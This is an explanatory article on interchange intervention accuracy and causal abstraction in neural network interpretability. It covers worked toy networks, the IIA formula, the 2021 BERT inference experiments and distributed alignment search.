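# Interchange intervention accuracy: testing whether a neural network implements a causal model, with paired sensitivity and invariance tests

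## Neural networks, causal models and the claim that one implements the other

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. To compute it, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, use the algorithm to predict the resulting output, and count how often the network's actual output matches. The measure comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn trained networks back into procedures that people can read.

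Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number it computes and change any of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that people can have all these low-level causal facts and still not understand the principles behind the network's behaviour. A useful description would be much shorter, such as "it checks whether the first two inputs differ, then looks at the third". The difficulty is telling whether the network works this way or the description only fits its outputs.

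### Activations, layers and token positions

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to them, producing numbers called activations. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes a vector, or list of activations, for every token position at every layer. Its internal state during a run is therefore a grid of vectors, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Some of the early experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens gives 240 vectors.

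BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes an update at each position and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. Attention, one of the operations inside a layer, moves information from one position's stream to another's. A single vector in the stream holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, which together encode information such as the token at that position, its place in the sentence, and the results of earlier layers' computations. Saying that a network stores a quantity "at layer 4, above the third token" means that the quantity is somewhere in the vector at that layer and position, perhaps mixed with much else.

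### Causal models and a running example

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that gives the variable's value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this definition for circuits, programs and Turing machines in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. To run the model, one sets the inputs and applies the mechanisms in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps that value whatever its usual causes do, while the other mechanisms work as before.

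The running example has three input bits, p, q and r. An intermediate variable X is p XOR q, which is 1 when exactly one of p and q is 1. The output is X AND r, which is 1 only when both X and r are 1. On the input p = 1, q = 1, r = 1, X is 0 and so is the output. If we intervene and hold X at 1, the output becomes 1, although p and q are still equal. No ordinary input puts the model in that state, so interventions can give information that ordinary runs cannot.

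A different algorithm computes the same function by taking p AND r, then q AND r, and then the XOR of those two results. We call this the AND-first algorithm and the original the XOR-first algorithm. When r is 0, both algorithms output 0, because every AND in them includes r. The table shows the four inputs with r = 1:

| Input with r = 1 | X = p XOR q | XOR-first output: X AND r | p AND r | q AND r | AND-first output: XOR of the two |
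|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0, q = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 1, q = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs match on all eight possible inputs, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which algorithm is running. An introduction to the subject from the Stanford AI Lab starts with the same problem, using a network that adds three numbers perfectly. The network may add the first two numbers and then the third, or it may do something else.

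A neural network also fits the definition of a causal model, with activations as variables and the arithmetic of each layer as mechanisms. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes BERT this way, as a grid of vectors in which each vector depends on all the vectors in the previous row. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore a claim about two causal models, one very large and one very small.

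For the running example, both networks are small enough to build by hand. Let ReLU(z) stand for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. An XOR-first network can have three hidden units:

- a = ReLU(p − q)
- b = ReLU(q − p)
- c = r

Its output is ReLU(a + b + c − 1). The units a and b are both 0 when p equals q, and exactly one of them is 1 when p and q differ, so a + b equals X. (Geiger and colleagues use the same pair of differences in a handmade network that compares two pairs of bits.) An AND-first network can start with two hidden units:

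- u = ReLU(p + r − 1), which equals p AND r
- v = ReLU(q + r − 1), which equals q AND r

Its next layer computes ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(v − u), and the output is their sum.

### Reading a variable and using it

The obvious way to look for X in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a variable's value from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activations contain information about that variable.

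A network can contain a variable's value without using it to compute the output. If we add two spare units, ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), to the AND-first network and give them outgoing weights of zero, a linear probe that adds the two together reads X without error on every input. But the network still computes its output from u and v alone, so changing the spare units' values has no effect on it. Geiger and colleagues built a similar case in 2021 from a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the full sum. Only the third has a non-zero weight to the output. A probe recovers i + j perfectly, and a researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the network adds in two steps, when the third unit adds all three numbers in one.

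The same mistake is easy to make with trained networks, because information about the input spreads widely through the layers whether or not anything later depends on it. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". An algorithm for this task needs one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words is more general; the word "not" then reverses the verdict. The researchers probed for this variable at 36 locations, at 12 layers above each of three tokens, and the probes did well at 34 of them. Because a common objection is that a strong probe can learn almost anything, they also checked that the same kind of probe did badly when the labels were random. The information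 was therefore present at nearly every location, but the probes could not show which of the 34 locations, if any, mattered for the answer.

Researchers can intervene on a network by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues used both probes and interventions on a BERT model they had trained on pairs of sentences with quantifiers such as "every" and "no" in both subject and object. Probes for the relation between the two object phrases succeeded at almost every location. But when they replaced the vector at a location with the one from another sentence pair, the output changed as their algorithm predicted at only a few locations.

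That contrast is good evidence that probes identify too many locations. It is weaker evidence that the remaining locations play no part, because replacing a whole vector also replaces all the other information in it, which alone can make a swap fail. Geiger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, suggesting that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit and that experiments on individual numbers within them might be necessary.

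### Causal abstraction

Informally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network always have matching effects. What counts as matching depends on an alignment, which is a proposal about which part of the network corresponds to each variable of the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define an alignment that gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a map from that group's activations to the variable's values. Some neurons may belong to no group.

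In the XOR-first network, X corresponds to the units a and b. The map sends (a, b) = (0, 0) to X = 0, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to X = 1. It has no entry for (1, 1), which no input produces. The unit c, a copy of r, does not correspond to any variable in the causal model.

With the alignment in place, there are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a result stated in the algorithm's terms. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the final state into values of the algorithm's variables. Or one can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm under it. Causal abstraction requires that both routes end in the same place:

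τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here N is the network, H is the causal model, and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all variables after the computation finishes, τ translates a state of the network into a state of the causal model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the causal model. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, and for all of the causal model's variables, not only the output. When it does, mathematicians say that the corresponding diagram commutes.

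On the input p = q = r = 1, the XOR-first network has a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and output 0. If we set a to 1 and leave b at 0, the output becomes ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, and the network's new state translates to X = 1 and output 1. We get the same result if we first translate the intervention "a = 1, b = 0" to "X = 1" and then run the causal model with r = 1 and X held at 1. The two results also agree in the remaining cases.

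The AND-first network does not implement the XOR-first algorithm. X cannot be computed from u and v, because both units are 0 on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), while X is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Later units do not help, because they depend only on u and v. The spare units from the probing example give the correct X on all eight inputs, but they fail under intervention. When p = q = r = 1, setting one spare unit to 1 leaves the network's output at 0, whereas setting X to 1 in the causal model makes its output 1. The XOR-first algorithm is therefore a false account of how this network gets its answers, even though the answers are correct and a probe can read X from the network perfectly.

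### Where the definition came from

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which their transitions correspond. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this requirement was too weak. One way to strengthen it is to require that the mapping also hold under interventions.

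The mathematics came from research on causal models in general, with no neural networks in view. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the two-route condition under the name "exact transformation". Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found it too permissive. The definition left researchers free to choose which interventions count and how to translate them, and with few enough interventions almost anything passes. In one of their examples, two entirely unrelated models each count as an abstraction of the other, because the only intervention on the list is to do nothing and each model has only one starting condition. (A purely behavioural test of the three-bit task has a milder form of the same weakness. It changes nothing except the inputs, and both algorithms pass.)

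Beckers and Halpern therefore tightened the definition in steps. The translation of states now determines the translation of interventions, and every intervention on the high-level model must have a counterpart in the low-level model. The strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to summarise a separate cluster of low-level variables. They illustrate the general idea with an election in which the low-level model has 99 individual votes and the high-level model has the totals for three groups of voters. Setting all of a group's votes translates into setting that group's total. Setting a single vote has no obvious translation, and the theory does not require one.

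The neural network work began separately. When Geiger and colleagues introduced the interchange intervention in 2020, they wrote that their method was "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper grounded it in Beckers and Halpern's theory of constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues showed that if swaps at a location agree with the algorithm for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The later *Causal Abstraction* removes the requirement that each variable have its own set of neurons, because this fits real networks badly. A variable can instead correspond to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons that other variables also use.

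Trained networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly. Even the best model in the 2021 experiments made mistakes on its own task, and Geiger and colleagues did not expect a perfect match with any simple algorithm. In practice, researchers measure how often the two routes agree. IIA measures this agreement for the output alone, as the share of tested swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same result.

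## How an interchange intervention is run and scored

### One swap, step by step

To test one swap, a researcher needs a causal model, a network, an alignment and two inputs. The alignment pairs a variable X of the causal model with a location L in the network, which may be a few units or the whole vector at one layer and token position. The researcher edits the network's run on one of the inputs, the base. The other input, the source, supplies the copied values. The test has four steps:

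1. Run the network on the source and store the activations at L.
2. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches L, write the stored activations over the ones that the base produced, and let the later layers continue as usual.
3. Make the matching change in the causal model. Work out the value of X on the source, then run the base with X held at that value. The result is the counterfactual output.
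4. Compare the two outputs. The network passes if its edited run gives the counterfactual output.

In the XOR-first network from the running example, X corresponds to the units a = ReLU(p − q) and b = ReLU(q − p), and c is a copy of r. The base input is (1, 1, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0).

| Run | a | b | c | Network's output | X | r | Causal model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
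| Base (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with a and b (or X) from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network passes. Both ordinary runs give 0 and the edited run gives 1, so the network could not have passed by repeating the answer to either input.

The AND-first network fails on the same pair, for which the causal model predicts an output of 1. Copying its two spare units leaves the output at 0 because nothing depends on them. Copying u and v, the units that do affect the output, also gives 0, since both are 0 on the source.

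With only two possible outputs, a network can easily match the prediction by chance. The Stanford AI Lab introduction gives an example with more possible outputs. Its causal model adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. The base is 1, 3, 5, which sums to 9, and the source is 4, 5, 6, which sums to 15. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives a prediction of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, which differs from both 9 and 15.

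The researcher doesn't need to decode X from the activations. The causal model gives the value of X on the source, and the researcher copies the activations from one run to the other without interpreting them. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding such locations, likewise says that the proposed correspondence specifies how to intervene and does not have to map activations to values of the variable. A probe, by contrast, does map activations to those values.

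### Why the values come from another input

An interchange intervention writes into L only values that the network itself produces on some real input. Other interventions can write any values there, and the Stanford AI Lab introduction mentions vectors of zeros and slightly perturbed copies of the original vector.

The main advantage of taking values from a source run is that X has a known value there, so the causal model predicts a definite output for the edited run. Arbitrary values often have no counterpart in the causal model. For example, no input to the XOR-first network sets both a and b to 1. If we set them both to 1 ourselves, the output is 1 when r is 0 and 2 when r is 1, and 2 is not a possible answer to the task. This behaviour is not evidence against the XOR-first algorithm, because the state (1, 1) does not represent any value of X.

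The meaning of zeros depends on the weights, so they are not necessarily a neutral choice. In this network, a = b = 0 means X = 0. In a trained network, a vector of zeros may lie far from anything the later layers normally receive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set values the model reaches.

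Copying guarantees only that the network produces the copied part of the state on some input. The rest of the state comes from the base, so the combination may be new. In the swap above, the combined state a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 also occurs on the ordinary input (1, 0, 1), but the AND network discussed below ends up in a state that no input produces.

### The formula for IIA

One swap gives a pass or a fail, and IIA is the share of passes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined it over all ordered pairs of inputs:

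IIA = (1 / |I|²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[ τ(N_{L←s}(b)) = H_{X←s}(b) ]

- I is the set of inputs and |I| is how many there are. The base b and the source s each range over all of I, which gives |I|² ordered pairs.
- N_{L←s}(b) is the network's output on b when L holds the activations it has on s.
- H_{X←s}(b) is the counterfactual output, which the causal model gives on b when X has the value it takes on s.
- τ translates the network's output into the causal model's terms. For a classifier, it picks the label with the highest score.
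- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Copying from s into b is a different test from copying from b into s, so the eight inputs in the running example give 64 ordered pairs. The XOR-first network passes on all 64 because, after the swap, a + b equals the source's X and c equals the base's r, so the output is the AND of those two values. The AND-first network passes on 48 of the 64, or 75%, whether we align X with the spare units or with u and v together. IIA therefore distinguishes the two networks even though they give the same answer to every input. However, aligning X with the spare units gives 75% even though those units don't affect the output, so a score well above zero can mean very little.

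When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test only checks whether the network answers that input correctly. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA restricted to such pairs is ordinary accuracy.

What counts as the same output depends on the task. For a classifier, the labels must match. The 2022 paper also tests a network that turns commands into sequences of moves on a grid, and there a swap passes only if the entire sequence matches.

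Most tasks have too many inputs to run every pair, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample. *Causal Abstraction* defines IIA as the expected rate of agreement under a chosen probability distribution over swaps. The same network, causal model and alignment can therefore get different scores depending on how the pairs are chosen.

Many algorithms have more than one intermediate variable, and a full test must also set several at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the formula for k variables X₁, …, X_k, each with its own location and its own source:

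IIA = (1 / |I|^(k+1)) · Σ_{b, s₁, …, s_k} 1[ τ(N_{L₁←s₁, …, L_k←s_k}(b)) = H_{X₁←s₁, …, X_k←s_k}(b) ]

The locations must not overlap, because otherwise two sources would write to the same place. Each test now uses one base and k sources, so the exponent is k + 1 and the number of tests grows quickly with k. *Causal Abstraction* works through a task in which the network receives two pairs of shapes and must output whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal, as opposed to one of each. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs. There are therefore 81² = 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate variables alone, and 81³ = 531,441 swaps that set both.

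### What a perfect score establishes

If IIA is 1 over every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the stated alignment. IIA is an average of zeros and ones, so it equals 1 only if every swap passes. We can then define a map that takes the activations L has on each input to the value X has on that input. This map can translate an intervention on L only if the intervention copies activations from some source input. All of those interventions have passed, so the network and the causal model agree on every intervention the map can translate.

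This argument requires testing every ordered pair. A sample of a thousand pairs with no failures supports the abstraction claim but does not prove it. The conclusion also covers only activations that some input produces, because the map is not defined for any others.

The map must also be consistent, meaning that two inputs with the same activations at L must have the same value of X. Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction relation fails otherwise. The AND-first network has this problem at u and v, which do not determine X. A perfect score rules out nearly every such case. Two sources with identical activations at L have identical effects on every base, so if all swaps pass, the causal model must also give the same outputs for both sources. The only exception is when the sources have different values of X but the difference never affects the causal model's output, which makes the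 distinction between those values unnecessary.

The 2022 result is also limited to a reduced causal model with only the inputs, the output and the one variable under test. In a longer algorithm, changing an early variable should also change the variables that depend on it, and comparing outputs does not check this. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) therefore warns that even a perfect IIA does not certify causal abstraction in the general sense.

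A failed swap counts against the combination of causal model and alignment, so either could be wrong. In a 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, a small network fails some swaps when each variable is aligned with one of two hidden units. The same network passes all of them when each variable is aligned with a direction that runs across both units, so the failures came from the first alignment rather than the causal model.

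### A network with perfect answers and an IIA of 81.25%

The 2022 paper illustrates the measure with a network that computes p AND q. The causal model copies p into an intermediate variable V₁ and q into another, V₂, then outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

| p | q | h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q | h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
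|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, so the two variables together give 32 swaps. The network passes 26 of them, or 81.25%.

In one of the six failures, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the swapped variable is V₁. In the causal model, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the counterfactual output is True. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. The sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, and the network outputs False.

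The swap fails because of the two small weights of 0.05. On the input (1, 1), the main weights contribute only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, below the threshold of 1. The network passes the threshold because h₁ also includes a little of q, and h₂ a little of p. In the failed swap, h₁ comes from an input where q is 0 and h₂ from one where p is 0, so both small contributions are missing. The unit h₁ therefore depends on q as well as p, even though one can read p from it without error.

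All six failures occur on swaps where the causal model predicts True. The network passes all 24 of the swaps where the model predicts False, but only two of the eight where it predicts True, and those two copy (1, 1) into itself and so change nothing. A network that always answered False would score 75% on the same test. The 81.25% score makes this network look like a good approximation even though it fails every swap that alters its state and should produce True.

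As Geiger and colleagues point out, the swap creates a state, h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, that none of the four inputs produces. The test is still relevant because the causal model treats V₁ and V₂ as separate quantities, which implies that any value of one should work with any value of the other. Testing that claim requires combinations that ordinary inputs may never produce. Someone who cares only about the network's answers to those four inputs can ignore the failure, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the causal model to predict the effect of edits.

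In the paper, the network is then repaired with interchange intervention training, which uses a swap as a training example and the counterfactual output as the correct label. One update raises the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changes the bias and the output weights. The failed swap now gives about 0.13 instead of −0.05, and all 32 swaps pass. The answers to the four inputs are the same as before, so no test of ordinary behaviour could distinguish the old network from the new one.

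### Scores below 1

The theory of approximate abstraction offers a way to interpret a score below 1 as partial success. To measure how closely a causal model abstracts a network, Geiger and colleagues choose a way to compare two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the comparisons. For IIA, each comparison scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is their average. The 2023 paper calls a causal model with an IIA of α an "α-on-average" approximate abstraction.

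Averaging is more lenient than taking the largest discrepancy over all interventions, which Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019. When outputs either match or do not, a single failed swap would give the worst possible score under their measure, so the AND network would do no better than one that failed every swap. Nearly every trained network would fail this standard, which is why an average is appealing. The drawback is that an IIA of 90% may come from scattered errors or from one kind of input on which the causal model is always wrong.

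Geiger and colleagues suggest that the higher the IIA, the more justified people are in reasoning about the causal model in place of the network. That seems right as a rule of thumb for comparing scores on the same set of pairs. But it does not supply a threshold, and the spare units scored 75% while providing no support for the causal model.

A score can also be low because the network is bad at the task, even if the causal model is a good one. One experiment in the 2022 paper uses grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test data contain combinations of digit and position that the training data leave out. A standard image network got 99.1% of the training grids right and none of the test grids. Its IIA, for a causal model that reads each digit and then looks up the right one, was 88.8% on training data and 20.6%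 on test data. The training figure is fairly high for a network not trained to have this structure. The test figure is little evidence about whether the causal model describes the network's method, because that method no longer gives correct answers. Many researchers therefore test only on inputs that the network answers correctly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, do this explicitly to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task.

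The reverse happened in another experiment in the 2022 paper. The researchers trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences, using extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences. BERT reached near-perfect accuracy but a very low IIA. Interchange intervention training on the same task brought both figures close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in BERT's middle or later layers.

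### The 2021 study of language inference

Before IIA was introduced, the 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues scored partial success differently. This study, which also contained the comparison with probes described earlier, ran swaps on a large scale.

The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences followed a template with quantifiers ("every", "some", "no", "not every") and optional adjectives, adverbs, and negation. The researchers compared BERT, which they trained further on the task, with a BiLSTM, an older design that processes text word by word in both directions. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. The BiLSTM got 99.4% of the training examples right but only 46.3% of the test examples.

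The causal model came from natural logic, a system for drawing inferences directly from sentences. The model compares matching words in two sentences, then combines the results into relations between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences. These steps form a tree, which the researchers split into smaller causal models with one intermediate variable each. One variable is the relation between the two object noun phrases. Suppose the first sentence is "some baker eats some stale bread" and the second is "some baker eats some bread". "Stale bread" entails "bread", and the first sentence entails the second. If a swap replaces the relation between the objects with the reverse relation from another example, the causal model's answer changes from entailment to neutral, as if the two objects had traded places.

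For each variable, the researchers tried dozens of locations in BERT's grid of vectors, mostly above the words that the variable depends on. At each location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They drew a graph with the examples as points and joined two examples if the swap passed in both directions. The score was the size of the largest clique, a set of examples that are all joined to one another. They required the clique to contain at least one pair for which the causal model predicts a changed output, because otherwise a location with no influence could score well.

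BERT scored highest on the relation between object noun phrases, at its fourth layer above the first sentence's object adjective. The largest clique there had 383 of the 1,000 examples, or 38.3%. For the BiLSTM, the same variable gave 0.7%. BERT's scores for the other twelve variables ran from 5.5% to 21.4%, and the BiLSTM never got above 2.5%. This is good evidence that the two networks differ internally, and that BERT uses something like the phrase relation on part of the data. It does not explain how BERT handles more than 60% of the sample.

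The researchers also tried 22 rival causal models, whose intermediate variable depended on the words in the object noun phrases plus one other word, or on all but one or two of those words. All of them scored lower than the original model, between 8.8% and 37.2%. The closest rival, which adds the first sentence's subject noun, scored lower by only 11 examples out of 1,000. Without a repeat on a second sample, that difference is little reason to prefer the original to this rival, though the results are strong evidence against the lowest-scoring rivals.

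Clique sizes and IIA are not directly comparable. In the AND network, 13 of the 16 swaps of V₁ pass, for an IIA of 81.25%. But every pair of different inputs that passes in both directions includes (0, 0), so the largest clique has two of the four inputs, or 50%. A single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique, but it lowers the number of passing swaps in IIA by only one.

Geiger and colleagues preferred cliques because the abstraction relation holds fully on the examples within a clique. They considered counting all the connections in the graph but rejected this because it lacked a similar theoretical basis. IIA, which followed a year later, is close to that count, and the theory of approximate abstraction later gave it a theoretical basis. Li and colleagues have since used the same kind of graph to find the inputs on which a causal model with a middling IIA is accurate. They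 look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass.

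## How the part of the network that carries a variable is found

A causal model does not specify where in the network its variables should be. In the running example we knew where X was because we built the network by hand. In a trained network we have to search, and a poor search can lead us to reject a correct causal model.

A network has far too many possible locations to try them all. A single layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million different groups of 16. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model used in several of the studies below, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each vector. Early studies therefore tried a short, hand-picked list of locations, usually whole vectors.

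### Whole vectors, neurons, features and directions

The two-unit network mentioned earlier, from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, shows why neither whole vectors nor single neurons are reliable choices. It computes p AND q with these units:

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to give h₁ and h₂, so each unit depends on both inputs. The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. The causal model is again V₁ AND V₂, where V₁ copies p and V₂ copies q. If the base is (0, 1) and we take V₁ from a source where p is 1, the causal model predicts True, whatever the source's q is.

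| What we copy | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | −0.26, False | 0.08, True |
| Both units | 0.08, True | −0.52, False |
| Only the part along the direction (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08, True | 0.08, True |

Copying h₁ alone fails in one case because h₂ also holds some of the information about p, and copying both units fails in the other because it also copies q. The direction (0.94, 0.34) combines both units and carries only p, so copying the component along it works for both sources.

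Larger networks have the same problem. Near the last layer, for example, the vector at the final token already contains the answer, so swapping the whole vector makes the network output the source input's answer.

A mask is more selective because it limits the swap to chosen neurons. Each neuron has a weight between 0 and 1, which gradient descent adjusts and pushes towards one end or the other. But a mask cannot separate two quantities that share the same neurons, and Li and colleagues note that networks often spread their representations over overlapping directions.

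Instead of neurons, researchers can apply a mask to principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, or to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. To make a swap, researchers express both vectors in terms of features, exchange the chosen features and convert the result back into an activation vector. The autoencoder learns its dictionary without using any causal model, so the dictionary may have no feature that matches the variable.

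The last option is a linear subspace, which is a set of one or more directions chosen specifically for the variable. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, compare all these candidates on tasks from MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods. In one task, a prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour coconuts are, and offers four labelled colours. The variable is the position of the correct option. These are the IIA scores for Gemma-2-2B:

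| Candidate | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33% | 33% |
| Whole vector | 44% | 77% |
| Mask over neurons | 63% | 84% |
| Mask over principal components | 52% | 81% |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 51% | 65% |
| Learned linear subspace (DAS) | 77% | 93% |

The network also scores about 33% on this kind of test without any intervention, so intervening on the random subspace is no better than doing nothing. The learned subspace scores highest on both measures. The autoencoder's low score comes from one particular dictionary, and on some other tasks in the benchmark, autoencoder features do about as well as neurons.

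### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace by gradient descent. The researcher picks a location whose vector has d numbers, and a number m of directions to swap. The method uses a d × d rotation matrix R, and each swap has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and take the vectors h_b and h_s at the location.
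2. Multiply both by R, which expresses them in rotated coordinates.
3. Replace the first m rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ to return to ordinary neurons, and let the later layers run.

If P is the matrix that keeps the first m coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edited vector is

h̃ = R⁻¹ [ P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b ]

R is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles and its inverse is its transpose. The formula therefore simplifies to

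h̃ = h_b + W Wᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The columns of W are the m directions, written in terms of the original neurons. The matrix W Wᵀ projects a vector onto the subspace they span, keeping only the part that lies along these directions. The edit subtracts the base from the source, projects the difference onto this subspace, and adds the result to the base.

In the AND network, the base (0, 1) has the state (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (1, 0) has the state (0.94, 0.34). Their difference is (1.28, −0.60). Its projection onto the unit vector (0.94, 0.34) is that same vector. Adding this projection to the base state gives (0.60, 1.28), the network's state on the input (1, 1).

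Many recent studies use a single direction per location. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) does so to test how language models track a word such as "what" that has moved from its usual place in the sentence. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns single directions for related constructions in several languages.

To learn R, DAS needs a loss that changes smoothly. IIA does not, because a swap either passes or fails. DAS instead uses the cross-entropy between the causal model's prediction and the edited network's output probabilities:

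Loss(R) = − Σ_b Σ_s log P_R( H_{X←s}(b) )

H_{X←s}(b) is the counterfactual output, as before, and P_R(y) is the probability that the network gives output y on the base after the swap. The loss is small when the edited network puts high probability on every counterfactual output. If there are several variables, each has its own block of rotated coordinates and its own source.

Training changes only the rotation R, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. Gradients pass back through the later layers to reach R. The researcher still has to choose the location and m, usually by training a separate rotation for each combination. Training can also end at a poor solution, so Geiger and colleagues ran it from three random starting points and reported the best result.

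DAS took its loss from interchange intervention training, the 2022 method that repaired the network that had an IIA of 81.25%. In that method, Geiger and colleagues fix the alignment in advance and train the network's weights, which is the reverse of DAS. Gradients flow into both the base run and the source run, so the layers below the swap receive two updates at once. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. On the test grids of the handwritten-digit task, where standard training had failed, the method reached an accuracy of 93.9% and an IIA of 94.9%. Training on extra grids made by exchanging digits between examples did nearly as well, reaching 90.9% and 92.0% respectively. Interchange intervention training is useful for building a network with a known structure, but it can't be used to find out how an existing network works, because it changes that network.

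### The hierarchical equality experiment

The first test of DAS used the task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers, of 16 or 32 neurons each, until they answered perfectly. They tried three causal models that all solve the task. The main one has two variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does. The second has only the left variable, and the third has a single variable for the identity of the first object.

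They compared DAS with two ways of using the original neurons. One tried every block of adjacent neurons, and the other took the neurons closest to the directions that DAS had found. At the first hidden layer, the best scores were:

| Causal model | DAS | Blocks of neurons | Neurons nearest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Left equality only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
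| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The two answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. DAS succeeded with both models that use equality and failed with the one that stores the first object's identity, which shows that it could not fit just any causal model to these networks. In the second layer, the score for both relations fell to at most 67%, and by the third it was close to 50%.

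Training a second rotation inside the subspace for left equality, to find the identity of the first object, again gave a score of about 50%. The network had computed whether the objects matched and did not keep their identities in that subspace. The same check gave a different result for BERT on the "plants" and "flowers" task from 2020. DAS reached 100% for the relation between the two words, but a smaller subspace inside the one it found carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT seems to have stored the two words side by side, which the perfect score for the relation did not show.

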